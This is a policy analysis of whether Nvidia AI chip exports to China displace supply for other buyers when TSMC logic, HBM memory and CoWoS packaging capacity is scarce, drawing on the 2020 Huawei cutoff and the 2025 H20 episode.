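# Assessing whether chip exports divert supply when foundry capacity is limited

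## How AI chips are made and what counts as diverted supply

Countries usually limit chip exports to keep computing power from a rival. Since 2025, the American debate has included another worry, that when the factories that make advanced chips are full, a chip made for a buyer abroad may mean one fewer for a buyer at home. Analysts call this diversion of supply. They often disagree about whether it has happened, because that depends on what the factories would have made, and for whom, without the export order.

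Most of the argument concerns AI chips that the US company Nvidia designs for sale to China. Nvidia buys production from foundries, companies that make chips to other firms' designs. Its main foundry is TSMC of Taiwan. In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of the most capable AI chips. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, the purpose was to stop China from gathering enough chips to develop or run AI models at scale. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced an exception for one strong Nvidia chip, the H200. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export licensing agency, followed with a rule requiring exporters to certify, among other things, that sales to China will not leave US customers short. The rule gives no method for checking this. *When Do More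 AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study by the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes one, and much of the vocabulary below comes from it.

### From wafer to finished chip

An AI chip is assembled from parts made in several factories. In Nvidia's H200, the logic die does the computing. TSMC makes it by patterning many copies onto a round silicon wafer and cutting them apart. The industry sorts manufacturing processes into generations with names such as 5nm and 3nm. The numbers no longer measure anything, but a smaller number means more densely packed transistors, which make a chip faster and more energy-efficient. The H200 uses 4N, a 4nm process customised for Nvidia. TSMC's annual report for 2025 describes its 4nm technology as an enhanced version of 5nm, so the two belong to one family.

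Six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to the logic die and feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the main suppliers. They make dies of DRAM, a common type of memory, then etch vertical channels through them, fill the channels with copper and stack the dies. The H200 uses stacks with eight layers ("8-Hi"), and a chip designed for those cannot accept stacks with twelve ("12-Hi").

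Advanced packaging joins the die and the memory into one product. TSMC's process for this is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The parts sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer whose dense wiring carries data between them. The H200 uses the CoWoS-S variant, in which the interposer is a single piece of silicon. CoWoS-L, which suits larger chips, has small silicon bridges embedded in an organic layer. A third variant, CoWoS-R, uses layers of wiring.

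Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that TSMC makes the logic die roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages it roughly 8 weeks before. The designer must have the memory by the time packaging begins. The gap between the two dates matters for diversion because a wafer patterned with H200 dies can only become H200s, while a memory stack can still go into any chip that accepts it until packaging begins about two months later.

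### The scarcest input sets the output

Every finished chip needs all three inputs, so the number of chips is the smallest of three quantities:

*finished chips = the least of (logic dies), (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip), (packaging places)*

Suppose that in one month Nvidia has 1,000 good H200 dies, 4,800 memory stacks and packaging capacity for 900 chips. Each chip needs six stacks, so Nvidia can ship 800 H200s, with 200 dies and packaging capacity for 100 chips left over. Memory is the binding input, the one that limits how many finished chips Nvidia can make. Another 60 stacks would allow ten more chips, while another 500 dies would allow none. An export order that used only spare dies would not reduce the supply to other buyers, but every six memory stacks it used would leave them with one fewer chip.

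Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, faced an extreme case of this limit. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the company could produce as many as 1.5 million AI chip dies in 2025 but would complete only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which the United States had put under export control in December 2024.

The input that most limits AI chip production changes over time. In July 2023, Patel, Xie and Wong (2023) named CoWoS packaging as the main limit in *AI Expansion*. Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and, by value, of its HBM, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production. It concluded that packaging and memory had been the main bottlenecks. That seems right for 2025, although the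 remaining wafers were not idle. Apple and Qualcomm are among TSMC's largest customers, and an AI chip designer can get more wafers by taking them from makers of phone chips, but it can take packaging from almost nobody except other AI chip designers. IFP judged that all three inputs were short by 2026.

How scarce an input is also depends on the period, so a claim of scarcity is hard to test without a stated period. Here, a product or input is supply constrained when buyers want more of it at current prices than manufacturers can make in the period considered. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, but Epoch AI, working from trade sources, estimated it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025. A buyer who could not get packaging in one quarter of 2024 faced a nearly fixed supply, even though capacity more than quadrupled over the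 two years.

### Booking capacity before choosing the product

Customers cannot order advanced chips from TSMC for production the next month. They typically begin talks two to three years before production, according to IFP, and some pay in advance to reserve capacity. Customers prepaid NT$291.1 billion (about US$9 billion) in 2024 to secure future capacity, according to the newsletter TechSoda's review of TSMC's annual report for that year. The annual report also says that foundry customers "generally do not place purchase orders far in advance" for a particular type of product, because designs and technology change too fast.

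Nvidia reserves a volume of production early and decides closer to production how much of it will go to each of its chips. A long-standing reservation therefore does not settle whether exports divert supply. If Nvidia booked wafers in 2024 and uses them to make chips for China in 2026, it could have used that capacity for other chips.

In March 2026, IFP described suppliers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as negotiating volumes and prices 6 to 12 months ahead, but Nvidia's purchasing suggests that this horizon has lengthened. In November 2025, Nvidia had $50.3 billion of supply commitments and was ordering ahead to secure components with long lead times, according to its financial commentary, reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. In the summer of 2026, its commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion within a quarter. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, attributed the rise mainly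 to memory and spoke of meeting demand "for the next several years", in remarks quoted by Jon Peddie Research. By November, commitments had reached $390 billion, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). These totals may not all cover the same items, but they show a clear increase. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), Kress said that the largest part of the supply commitments fell in the first three years and that Nvidia would use them "to build the products that we need".

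Reserved capacity is flexible until a supplier starts making something specific, and much less flexible afterwards. In early 2025 Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase obligations tied to the H20, a weaker chip made for China. Nvidia's quarterly filing of May 2026 still lists the charge as the main reason for the low margin in the early 2025 period. Nvidia would not have recorded this loss if it could have used all of those parts and orders for other chips at full value.

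A long wait for AI chips does not by itself prove a shortage, because even a factory with spare capacity takes about 16 weeks from the start of logic production to make them, according to Epoch AI's figures. The backlog that matters for diversion is the queue on top of this normal lead time. Company reports, however, often count every undelivered order as backlog, including those already moving through the factory on schedule.

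If a chip takes 16 weeks to make and a supplier ships 100 a week, a backlog of 1,600 chips means that nobody is waiting longer than production requires. If the backlog is 4,000 chips and output is the same, a new customer waits 40 weeks, 24 of them in a queue. An export order that joins or jumps that queue can delay other customers. Nvidia described this kind of queue in August 2026, when customers' forecasts implied that its sales would double in the next fiscal year but its supply allowed growth of about 70 per cent.

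### What "diversion" means

In export control, "diversion" usually refers to smuggling, or more broadly to goods that reach a forbidden user or country by a concealed route. A company that buys servers in Malaysia and secretly ships them on to China has diverted them, and enforcers have to find out where the chips went. Displaced supply is different because it can result from a legal sale in which every chip goes where the licence says. From here on, "diversion" means only displacement.

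Chip exports can divert supply in two ways. Inventory diversion is the export of finished chips that a domestic customer would otherwise have bought. Capacity diversion is the use of manufacturing inputs for export chips when those inputs would otherwise have gone into comparable or better chips for domestic customers. Both depend on what suppliers would have made, and for whom, without the export, which nobody can observe directly. Counting the chips sent to China measures the size of the export, but not how much supply, if any, other buyers lost because of it.

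For example, a factory with one domestic buyer and one foreign buyer can make 100 chips a month, all of one type. The foreign buyer orders 20, and the factory fills that order first. The domestic buyer's loss depends on how many chips it wanted.

| Domestic orders | Domestic deliveries without the export | Domestic deliveries with the export | Chips displaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
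| 90 | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| 120 | 100 | 80 | 20 |

The factory exports 20 chips in all three rows. With domestic orders of 70, it has spare capacity for 30 chips, so the domestic buyer gets everything it ordered with or without the export. With domestic orders of 120, the factory would have sold its whole output at home, so each exported chip displaces one domestic chip. In the middle row, only half of the export order fits into spare capacity, so the displacement rate (the share of an export order's inputs that would otherwise have gone to other buyers) is 50 per cent.

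The outcome also depends on which buyer the factory serves first. If the factory in the middle row served its domestic buyer first, it would deliver 90 chips at home and 10 abroad, and the exports would displace no domestic supply.

Even when a factory is full, an export does not necessarily harm the domestic buyer. Suppose a third customer, in Japan, is next in line for any capacity that comes free. Cancelling the export then sends 20 more chips to Japan and none to the domestic buyer, so the domestic loss is zero even though the displacement rate is 100 per cent. Real disputes depend on who is next in line more often than the simple picture suggests, because TSMC has hundreds of customers and the US rule covers only chips for use in the United States.

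The table also counts a displaced chip as lost for good, though often it is only delayed. In a factory that makes 100 chips a month and always has a queue, an extra order of 20 delays every order behind it by a fifth of a month, or about six days. If strong foreign demand persuades the owner to add machines, some of the exported chips come from capacity that would not otherwise exist. The size of this effect depends on supply elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when price rises one per cent. The period matters here too, because a factory that cannot raise output within a quarter may be able to raise it a good deal within two years.

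Finished chips require a different comparison because they have already been made. If Nvidia has 50 unsold chips in a warehouse and sends 30 to China, the issue is whether a domestic customer would have bought any of those 30. A US buyer may refuse a chip at $34,000 but want it at $27,000, so the relevant price is the one offered to the Chinese customer. IFP counts an export as inventory diversion if even one US customer would have bought at that price. This is a logical test of whether any diversion occurred, but it doesn't measure how much, since one US customer willing to buy one chip would satisfy it.

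One chip can raise both issues at different times. Before production starts, the concern is the capacity it will take up. Once the chip is finished, refusing a licence cannot recover the wafer space and memory used to make it, though it might discourage the next production run. The only choice left for that chip is who gets it. Officials can still ask whether making it displaced something else, and IFP argues that they should for H200s built for China in early 2026.

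### The Nvidia chips in dispute

Four Nvidia chips come up repeatedly. The H20 and H200 belong to the Hopper generation, the B200 belongs to its successor, Blackwell, and Rubin came next. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second on numbers in FP8, an 8-bit format common in AI work.

| Chip | Release | Process | Memory | Packaging | Speed (FP8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2024, for China | 4N | HBM3 | CoWoS-S | Less than a sixth of the H200's |
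| H200 | 2024 | 4N | Six 8-Hi stacks of HBM3e | CoWoS-S | About 1,980 |
| B200 | Shipping by mid-2025 | 4NP (improved 4nm) | Eight 8-Hi stacks of HBM3e | CoWoS-L | About 4,500 |
| Rubin | August 2026 | 3nm | HBM4 | CoWoS-L | No comparable figure |

The H20's speed is based on a comparison by McGuire, who calls the chip a degraded H200 and says the H200 has over six times its processing power. Nvidia advertises that Rubin delivers 30 times the output per megawatt of the last Blackwell systems. That figure measures the energy efficiency of whole racks, so it does not belong in a column of speeds per chip. Nvidia sells Rubin mainly in such racks, called Vera Rubin NVL72, which brought in $20 billion in the quarter to October 2026, according to Shilov.

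The columns for process, memory and packaging show where these chips compete. The H200 and B200 use the same memory part, so a stack that goes into one is unavailable to the other. IFP calls this unit rivalry. Nvidia can shift these stacks between its own products without any change at the memory maker, so other buyers can be affected quickly. One passage in IFP's study lists the B200 with taller 12-Hi stacks, while the rest of the study, including its calculations, uses 8-Hi. If 12-Hi were correct, the two chips would not share a memory part and would compete less directly.

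Capacity rivalry is a looser link, in which chips need different parts made largely on the same equipment. IFP uses a threshold of roughly 70 per cent shared equipment but does not treat it as strict. The H200 and Rubin, for example, use logic dies made on different processes, but TSMC's advanced processes share 85 to 90 per cent of their tools, and TSMC regularly converts 5nm lines to 3nm. The two chips also use different generations of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but SK Hynix and Micron, which together hold close to 80 per cent of the HBM market, make the DRAM dies for both generations on the same process. Making more H200s can therefore reduce Rubin output, but only after TSMC or a memory maker changes its production plan. A brief run of export chips may end before that happens, while steady demand over a year or two could hold back the conversion of a whole production line.

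### Three questions for each case

IFP's test for capacity diversion has three conditions, and they work as questions for any export, whichever chip or country it involves.

1. Do the export chip and the domestic chip share an input?
2. Is a shared input scarce in the period that matters?
3. Who would otherwise have received it?

The claim fails if the answer to either of the first two questions is "no", or if the answer to the third is a buyer outside the country concerned. The inputs a chip needs are largely a matter of engineering, and outsiders can often work them out from published specifications. Scarcity shows up in prices, delivery times and what suppliers tell their investors. The scarce input must be the shared one, so a shortage of HBM has no bearing on an export chip that contains none.

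The third question is the hardest because the answer depends on private decisions. If Nvidia fills a Chinese order from capacity it has already booked, the likely losers are other Nvidia customers, and Nvidia's order book should show who they are. If it obtains extra capacity from a fully booked TSMC, the loser may be Google, Amazon or AMD, or it may be Apple, in which case the United States gives up phone chips but no AI computing. Nvidia does not know enough about other companies' orders to tell which. IFP therefore advises BIS to ask TSMC and the memory makers, who know which customer is next in line.

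## Huawei's loss of access to TSMC in 2020

In 2020, a US rule forced TSMC to stop supplying Huawei, then probably its second-largest customer, while most of TSMC's factories were busy. This came close to a test of who gets a foundry's capacity when one customer's orders are removed. Huawei ordered mostly phone chips, not AI chips, but the question is the same. If other buyers were waiting, they should have taken over Huawei's capacity within months. Otherwise, machines should have stood idle and TSMC's revenue should have dropped.

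### The rule and its two dates

The United States cut Huawei off from American suppliers in 2019. On 15 May 2020 it extended the restrictions to foreign chipmakers that use US equipment, including TSMC. From that day, these chipmakers needed a US licence to process new orders from Huawei or its chip design arm, HiSilicon, and they had until 14 September to ship existing orders, according to Caixin Global's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under US Sanctions* (2020).

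In July, TSMC said on its *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020) that it had accepted no new orders from Huawei and started no new production for it since 15 May, and that it planned no shipments to Huawei after 14 September. In October, chief executive C.C. Wei confirmed on the *Q3 2020 Earnings Call* (2020) that TSMC would ship nothing to Huawei in the fourth quarter.

An advanced wafer takes months to make, so the capacity Huawei had used became available gradually. Machines at the start of the process received no new Huawei wafers from mid-May, while machines at the end were still finishing earlier ones in the summer. TSMC therefore needed replacement orders about four months before its revenue from Huawei stopped.

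### How much capacity Huawei gave up

TSMC's accounts list, without naming them, the customers that each provide at least 10 per cent of its revenue. "Customer B" provided 14 per cent in 2019 and 12 per cent in 2020, when it spent NT$167.4 billion (about US$5.7 billion). Gizchina's *TSMC’s Q3 net profit soars by 36%* called Huawei the second-largest customer, which would make it Customer B.

The timing of TSMC's revenue makes it probable that Customer B was Huawei. Analysts on the company's calls put China's share of revenue at 23 per cent in the third quarter of 2020 and in the middle single digits in the fourth, a fall of roughly 18 percentage points. If Customer B was Huawei, it made all its 2020 purchases by mid-September, and they came to about 17 per cent of TSMC's revenue for the first three quarters, close to the fall in China's share. The annual figure of 12 per cent therefore understates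 the loss, because TSMC had to replace a customer that had been providing about a sixth of its revenue.

### How quickly TSMC refilled it

In July an analyst asked whether TSMC's most advanced lines would be underused for a time. Wei expected no problem, even at 5nm, then the newest process, but chief financial officer Wendell Huang called some short-term impact "inevitable". On the same call TSMC raised its forecast for 2020 revenue growth to above 20 per cent, including the effect of the US rule, and cited this as a sign that it was "relatively progressing well" in filling the gap. In October it raised the forecast again, to about 30 per cent. In January, on TSMC's *Q4 2020 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2021), Huang reported that revenue had grown 31.4 per cent in US dollars.

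The table covers TSMC from the last full quarter of Huawei shipments to the second full quarter without them. The figures for early 2021 come from TSMC's *TSM Q1 2021 Earnings Call* (2021) and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Expects Chip Shortages Into 2022, Ups CapEx to $30 Billion*. TSMC describes utilisation, the share of capacity in use, only in words.

| Quarter | Shipments to Huawei | Revenue (US$ billion) | From 5nm | From 7nm | From 16nm | Utilisation |
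|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2020 | Yes | 10.4 | None listed | 36% | 18% | High |
| Q3 2020 | Until 14 September | 12.1 | 8% | 35% | 18% | Much higher than expected |
| Q4 2020 | None | 12.7 | 20% | 29% | 13% | Extremely high |
| Q1 2021 | None | 12.9 | 14% | 35% | 14% | Relatively lower |

TSMC's total revenue never dipped, but this alone is weak evidence that other customers took over Huawei's capacity, because growth in 5nm, where TSMC was still installing machines, more than accounts for the increase in the fourth quarter of 2020. The older processes are a better test. If wafer revenue moved in line with total revenue, TSMC's revenue from everything except 5nm fell by about 9 per cent in the fourth quarter. In the first quarter of 2021 it was back within 1 per cent of its level in the third quarter of 2020, when Huawei was still taking deliveries.

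Other customers replaced Huawei's revenue on the older processes about six months after the last shipment to Huawei. The recovery was uneven, with 7nm revenue about 6 per cent above its third-quarter level and 16nm revenue about 17 per cent below. Higher prices probably don't explain the recovery, because Wei had said in October that TSMC would not use the shortage to charge more for wafers.

TSMC's factories filled up sooner than one would infer from its revenue. By October, five months after TSMC started its last wafers for Huawei, Huang described utilisation as very high "across almost all the nodes" (processes). In the fourth quarter TSMC was also making wafers that it would not ship until the next quarter, which helps explain how revenue from older processes could fall while the machines were nearly full.

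The evidence for 5nm is less clear. In July TSMC expected the process to provide about 8 per cent of wafer revenue in 2020, down from an earlier forecast of 10 per cent. It blamed late equipment deliveries caused by the pandemic. An analyst asked whether the loss of a sanctioned customer was also responsible, and Huang did not answer directly. Chairman Mark Liu said that by January demand for 5nm was stronger than TSMC had expected three months earlier.

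### Who took the capacity

TSMC did not say which customers took Huawei's place. In July, Wei was asked how the company was working with them to limit the effect of losing Huawei, but he declined to explain, calling this "our company's strategy". TSMC's revenue by product type gives some indication that the replacement orders came at first mainly from companies that buy or design phone chips. Revenue from smartphone chips rose by 13 per cent from the third quarter to the fourth, even though TSMC had just lost a major phone maker. Revenue from high-performance computing, which includes processors for PCs and servers, fell by 14 per cent.

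Apple is the most obvious candidate to have taken up Huawei's capacity. TSMC's largest customer, probably Apple, increased its spending by 36 per cent in 2020 (Taipei Times, 2021), which accounted for about a third of TSMC's growth that year. However, Apple launched new phones with 5nm chips in October and would have needed many more wafers anyway. Customers too small for TSMC to list individually accounted for about 60 per cent of the growth, and their combined spending rose by about a quarter. The annual figures do not show which customers used the capacity Huawei had given up, but they fit better with it being spread across many customers than with it going to one.

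If Apple took some of Huawei's capacity, part of the benefit went to a US company, but the capacity was used for phone chips. Nvidia's reported shift of capacity from the H200 to Rubin in March 2026 was different because both chips are Nvidia's own.

### Whether Huawei's rush orders delayed others

Huawei had good reason to stockpile. AnandTech's *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments in September* reported widespread speculation that Huawei had placed very large orders before the ban, and Gizchina reported that the stockpiling lifted TSMC's third-quarter results. In July an analyst asked TSMC whether Huawei had brought purchases forward, and Huang declined to comment on a specific customer.

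The accounts also support this. If Customer B was Huawei, its average monthly spending rose 55 per cent, from NT$12.7 billion in 2019 to NT$19.7 billion in 2020 up to mid-September. Some of that rise may reflect ordinary growth or a move to more expensive chips, but its size is what one would expect from stockpiling.

It is much less certain whether the rush delayed other customers. TSMC started no wafers for Huawei after 15 May, so a surge could have delayed other customers' wafers only before then. Some delay is plausible because utilisation was already high that spring. But consumer demand was weak in the first half of the year, and TSMC's smartphone revenue fell by 4 per cent in the second quarter, so some of the extra Huawei wafers may have used capacity that other phone companies did not want.

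Huawei's stockpiling is unlikely to have been the main cause of the carmakers' chip shortage, the best-known of the period, though it could have contributed by adding to a backlog earlier in 2020. According to TSMC, automotive customers were still cutting their orders in the third quarter of that year. Their demand recovered suddenly in the fourth quarter, after Huawei had lost access to TSMC, but production lines were already full with other customers' orders. Wei said that most of the shortage was in older processes such as 40nm and 55nm.

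### How much the episode proves

TSMC quickly refilled the capacity Huawei had used, which suggests that capacity taken from a Chinese customer would not lie idle. This does not show that Huawei's orders had been displacing other customers' chips one for one, because that depends on what those customers would have ordered and received if Huawei had stayed.

The pandemic helps to explain why TSMC found buyers so easily. People working and studying at home bought PCs, and chip designers built up stocks in case supply chains failed. This limits how far the result applies to years with lower demand, but it does not weaken the case that TSMC reused the capacity. Even in 2020, some capacity stayed unused. The industry as a whole had too much 28nm capacity in July, and TSMC's own 28nm lines were still not full in October.

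Stockpiling by other customers raises a further doubt, because a wafer bought for stock is weak evidence of urgent need. TSMC expected its customers' stocks to end 2020 above the usual seasonal level, but in January 2021 it reported that they had fallen during the fourth quarter and were close to normal. This suggests that most of the chips that replaced Huawei's were going into products, although the figure covers only stocks held by chip designers, not those further down the supply chain.

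TSMC's growth is a bigger problem for the inference. According to its *2020 Annual Report*, TSMC shipped 12.4 million wafers in 2020, up from 10.1 million in 2019. The increase came partly from new equipment and partly from fuller use of existing lines. TSMC gave the fuller use as a main reason for its higher profit margin that year. Other customers could therefore have bought more wafers in 2020 even if Huawei had stayed. The recovery of 7nm revenue by early 2021 is better evidence of reuse than TSMC's total growth, but it too may partly reflect added capacity.

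Huawei's exit also created some of the demand that replaced its orders. On the October call, Sebastian Hou, an analyst at the brokerage CLSA, said other phone makers were buying aggressively because they assumed Huawei would be out of the market the following year. People who could no longer buy a Huawei phone would probably buy another brand, and TSMC might well make the chip for that phone too.

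In a simplified example, a foundry can make 100 wafers a month. A customer that wants 17 of them leaves, and the foundry is soon making 96 for everyone else.

| Replacement orders that exist only because the customer left | What others would have ordered had it stayed | Room for its 17 wafers | Wafers displaced | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 4 | 13 | 76% |
| 5 | 91 | 9 | 8 | 47% |
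| 10 | 86 | 14 | 3 | 18% |

An outside observer would see the same nearly full factory in all three rows, but the displacement rate ranges from about three-quarters to less than a fifth, depending on how much demand moved from the departing customer to its rivals. TSMC's public figures do not show which row is closest to what happened. When an analyst asked in July how much of the year's growth came from stockpiling, market share gains and demand for advanced processes, Wei said TSMC could not separate them clearly.

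TSMC seems to have had some spare capacity in its advanced processes after Huawei left, which is another reason for caution. In January 2021 Wei said that the shortage was not in 5nm or 7nm, and that TSMC was moving some customers from older processes to more advanced ones where it had more capacity. On the same assumption as before, 5nm revenue then fell by more than 25% in the first quarter of 2021, as phone orders eased after the autumn launches. TSMC's 7nm lines were well used, but probably didn't have a long queue of customers. If Huawei had stayed, its orders might have created a shortage there, but TSMC could probably have filled some of them without displacing other customers, especially after the autumn peak.

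Any displacement would also have shrunk as TSMC expanded. TSMC spent $17.2 billion on equipment and buildings in 2020 and planned to spend $25 billion to $28 billion in 2021, which it raised to about $30 billion in April. But it still expected shortages to last into 2022 and hoped to offer customers more capacity in 2023.

For AI chips, the episode is evidence only about logic wafers. Phone processors use neither high-bandwidth memory nor CoWoS packaging, so Huawei's departure does not show how quickly another buyer would take up freed supply of either.

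## Nvidia's H20 sales to China in 2025

Nvidia's H20, the weaker AI chip it made for China, needs memory and advanced packaging as well as logic wafers. It therefore allows a fuller test of whether exports divert supply than Huawei's phone chips did. In April 2025 the US government stopped H20 sales to China, leaving Nvidia with several hundred thousand chips it could not deliver and production capacity it no longer needed. What happened to them helps show whether the H20 had been taking supply from other buyers. The analyst Gregory Allen made an argument implying that it had, but Nvidia denied this.

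### How sales stopped

Nvidia sold about 1 million H20s in 2024, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate cited in Business Day's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (2025). By March 2025, Chinese demand exceeded supply. The server maker H3C warned of a shortage and planned to favour long-term customers with higher-margin orders, according to Fidelity's *China's H3C warns of Nvidia AI chip shortage amid surging demand*.

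On 9 April the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia expected charges of $5.5 billion, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. In May Nvidia put the final charge at $4.5 billion. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect and had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion. It expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter.

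In mid-July Nvidia said the government had assured it that licences would be granted. By then it had cancelled customers' orders and the capacity it had booked at TSMC, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China restart faces production obstacles, The Information reports*. TSMC had switched the production lines to other customers' chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said restarting the supply chain would take nine months and the decision to do so would depend on orders. Later that month Nvidia ordered 300,000 more H20s from TSMC, on top of 600,000 to 700,000 in stock, according to the sources cited in TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Adds 300K H20 Orders on China Demand Surge* (2025).

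The government then licensed sales to some Chinese customers and expected 15 per cent of the revenue in return. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August, chief financial officer Colette Kress said that Nvidia had shipped nothing under those licences, but that it had enough supply to ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if politics allowed, and could build more. However, The Information had reported that Nvidia was asking the suppliers Amkor and Samsung to wind down their H20 work, so it is unclear how much of the July order TSMC made.

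By this point the Chinese government was discouraging purchases. It had suggested that the H20 might contain hidden backdoors, which Nvidia denied. In September the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told leading technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's AI chips and cancel existing orders, according to Reuters' *Jensen Huang says Nvidia caught in 'larger agendas' of US-China clash* (2025). The instruction covered the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip for China, which several companies had begun testing. McGuire thinks China's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. Whatever the motive, an estimate of displaced supply based on how many chips the United States was willing to license would have been too high.

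### Allen's argument

In March 2025, a month before the licence requirement, Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. He wrote that Nvidia was "supply constrained, not demand constrained". Since 2022, many customers had been willing to buy every Nvidia chip that TSMC could make. Without export controls, Nvidia's extra sales to China would therefore have come at the expense of customers elsewhere, overwhelmingly in the United States.

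Allen's most vivid evidence is a story Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison told in September 2024 about a dinner at which he and Elon Musk begged Huang for more chips. The story shows that two very large buyers wanted more chips than Nvidia had allotted them, but it includes no quantities or delivery times. Allen also wrote that shortages of TSMC capacity had held back Nvidia's revenue growth.

The argument is strongest for the chips it directly concerns, the powerful ones that Nvidia would have sold to China without controls. If a Chinese company and a US company both want the same H100, one of them has to wait. The paper also describes a nearly identical case among chips that Nvidia did export. After the 2022 controls, Nvidia made the A800 for China by blowing electrical fuses on A100s, its leading chips before the H100, to slow their connections to other chips. Until Nvidia blew the fuses,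 it could have sold each chip to a US buyer as an A100.

The H20 is a harder case because few US customers wanted it. Allen's reasoning applies only if Nvidia could have used the same inputs to make products they did want. The shortage in China in March 2025 fits his view that supply was tight, but stockpiling could also explain it. Chinese companies had reason to stockpile because US officials had been considering curbs on the H20 since at least January.

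Allen also assumes that most of the displaced chips would have gone to Americans. Nvidia's figures support this as a claim about who buys the chips. On Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Kress said that US-based customers placed over 99 per cent of the orders for H100, H200 and Blackwell computing products billed to Singapore, a centre for invoicing. The evidence that the chips would have run in the United States is weaker. Huang estimated in August that the country had about 60 per cent of the world's computing power, and US cloud companies also build data centres abroad.

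A further assumption is that Nvidia's total output would have been the same with or without Chinese demand. That is reasonable over one quarter. But over the three years Allen discusses, Nvidia might have ordered more capacity if it had expected to sell more chips in China, and some of the chips sold there would then not have reduced supply to other buyers.

### Nvidia's reply

On the August call, Huang mentioned a "buzz" that H100s and H200s were sold out. Reports of a shortage followed, and some blamed the H20. On 2 September Nvidia replied on X, in a post that TipRanks reproduced, that it had "more than enough H100/H200 to satisfy every order without delay." It called the rumour that the H20 had reduced its supply of H100s, H200s or Blackwell chips "categorically false" and said that "selling H20 has no impact on our ability to supply other NVIDIA products."

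Huang's remark and the post can both be right because they concern different markets, although Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says its H100/H200 GPUs are not sold out* (2025) argued otherwise. Nvidia explained that its cloud partners could rent out every H100 and H200 they had running, while Nvidia could still fill new orders for chips. A cloud company with no spare chips to rent out needs power and a building before it can install more, and Huang named both as limits on growth on the August call.

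The post does not settle the matter, however, because Nvidia promised delivery without delay only for the H100 and H200, which by then were its older products. McGuire cites reporting that Blackwell chips would make up 80 per cent of Nvidia's AI chip output in 2025. If US customers had moved on to Blackwell, a surplus of H200s would not show that they had all the chips they wanted. On the August call, Kress said that Nvidia was making about 1,000 racks of its newest Blackwell chips a week and expected to make more as capacity grew. Nvidia still seemed to be limited by production, although she did not say that orders were waiting.

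In September 2025 Nvidia had a large stock of H20s, and shipping a finished chip to China uses no additional wafers or memory. Nvidia was therefore almost certainly right that sales from that stock would not reduce other supply. Its denial that the H20 had reduced other supply in the past is a much bigger claim, and the post gave no production figures to support it. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in the answer because Congress was debating that autumn whether to give US buyers priority under the GAIN AI Act.

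### What the H20 shared with other Nvidia chips

The H20 competed with other Nvidia chips only for the inputs they shared, and it shared more with the Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) than with Blackwell. The table combines the specifications given earlier with the names of two H20 suppliers from APH Networks' *Nvidia responds to reports that its H20 GPU for China is ending*.

| Input | H20 | Compared with the H100 and H200 | Compared with Blackwell |
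|---|---|---|---|
| Logic die | TSMC's 4N process | Same process, probably the same die design | Improved version of the same process (4NP) |
| Memory | HBM3 from Samsung | Same generation as the H100's, older than the H200's | Older generation |
| Packaging | CoWoS-S, with Amkor involved | Same variant | Different variant (CoWoS-L) |

The die is probably the same because the H20 appears to be a Hopper chip with much of its computing power switched off. Huang implied as much in May, when he said that Nvidia could not "reduce Hopper further" to meet the new rule. But Nvidia could have made some H20s from dies too flawed for an H200, because the H20 is so much slower. Allen explains that Nvidia builds spare parts into its chips so that it can switch off defective sections and still sell the rest. H20s made from flawed dies would have taken no usable dies from US buyers, though they would still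 have needed memory and packaging.

The H20's effect on the supply of other chips could depend heavily on what Amkor, a packaging company, did. If Amkor joined the H20's die to its memory, it may have added packaging capacity beyond TSMC's. If it handled only later steps, each H20 still used some of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. Similarly, the H20's memory could have been used in H100s only if Nvidia had approved Samsung's stacks for the H100.

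In 2024 US customers were mainly buying Hopper chips, and packaging was scarce. Making a million H20s that year probably reduced the supply of H100s and H200s, unless Amkor provided most of the packaging. By mid-2025 most new chips were Blackwells, which needed newer memory and a different type of packaging than the H20. The input the two shared most closely was logic wafers, which were probably not the scarcest input. Allen's argument is therefore a better fit for 2024, and Nvidia's denial for mid-2025.

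The H20 brought in a substantial share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to April 2025, about 12 per cent, even though sales stopped almost three weeks before the quarter ended. Its share of Nvidia's wafers was probably higher, because a slowed-down chip sells for less than a full-speed one but uses the same wafer area.

### What happened to the cancelled capacity

If The Information's two sources were right, TSMC found other work for the H20 lines within about three months. Capacity that a Chinese order had occupied was also reused in 2020. This supports Allen's general point that others were waiting for such capacity.

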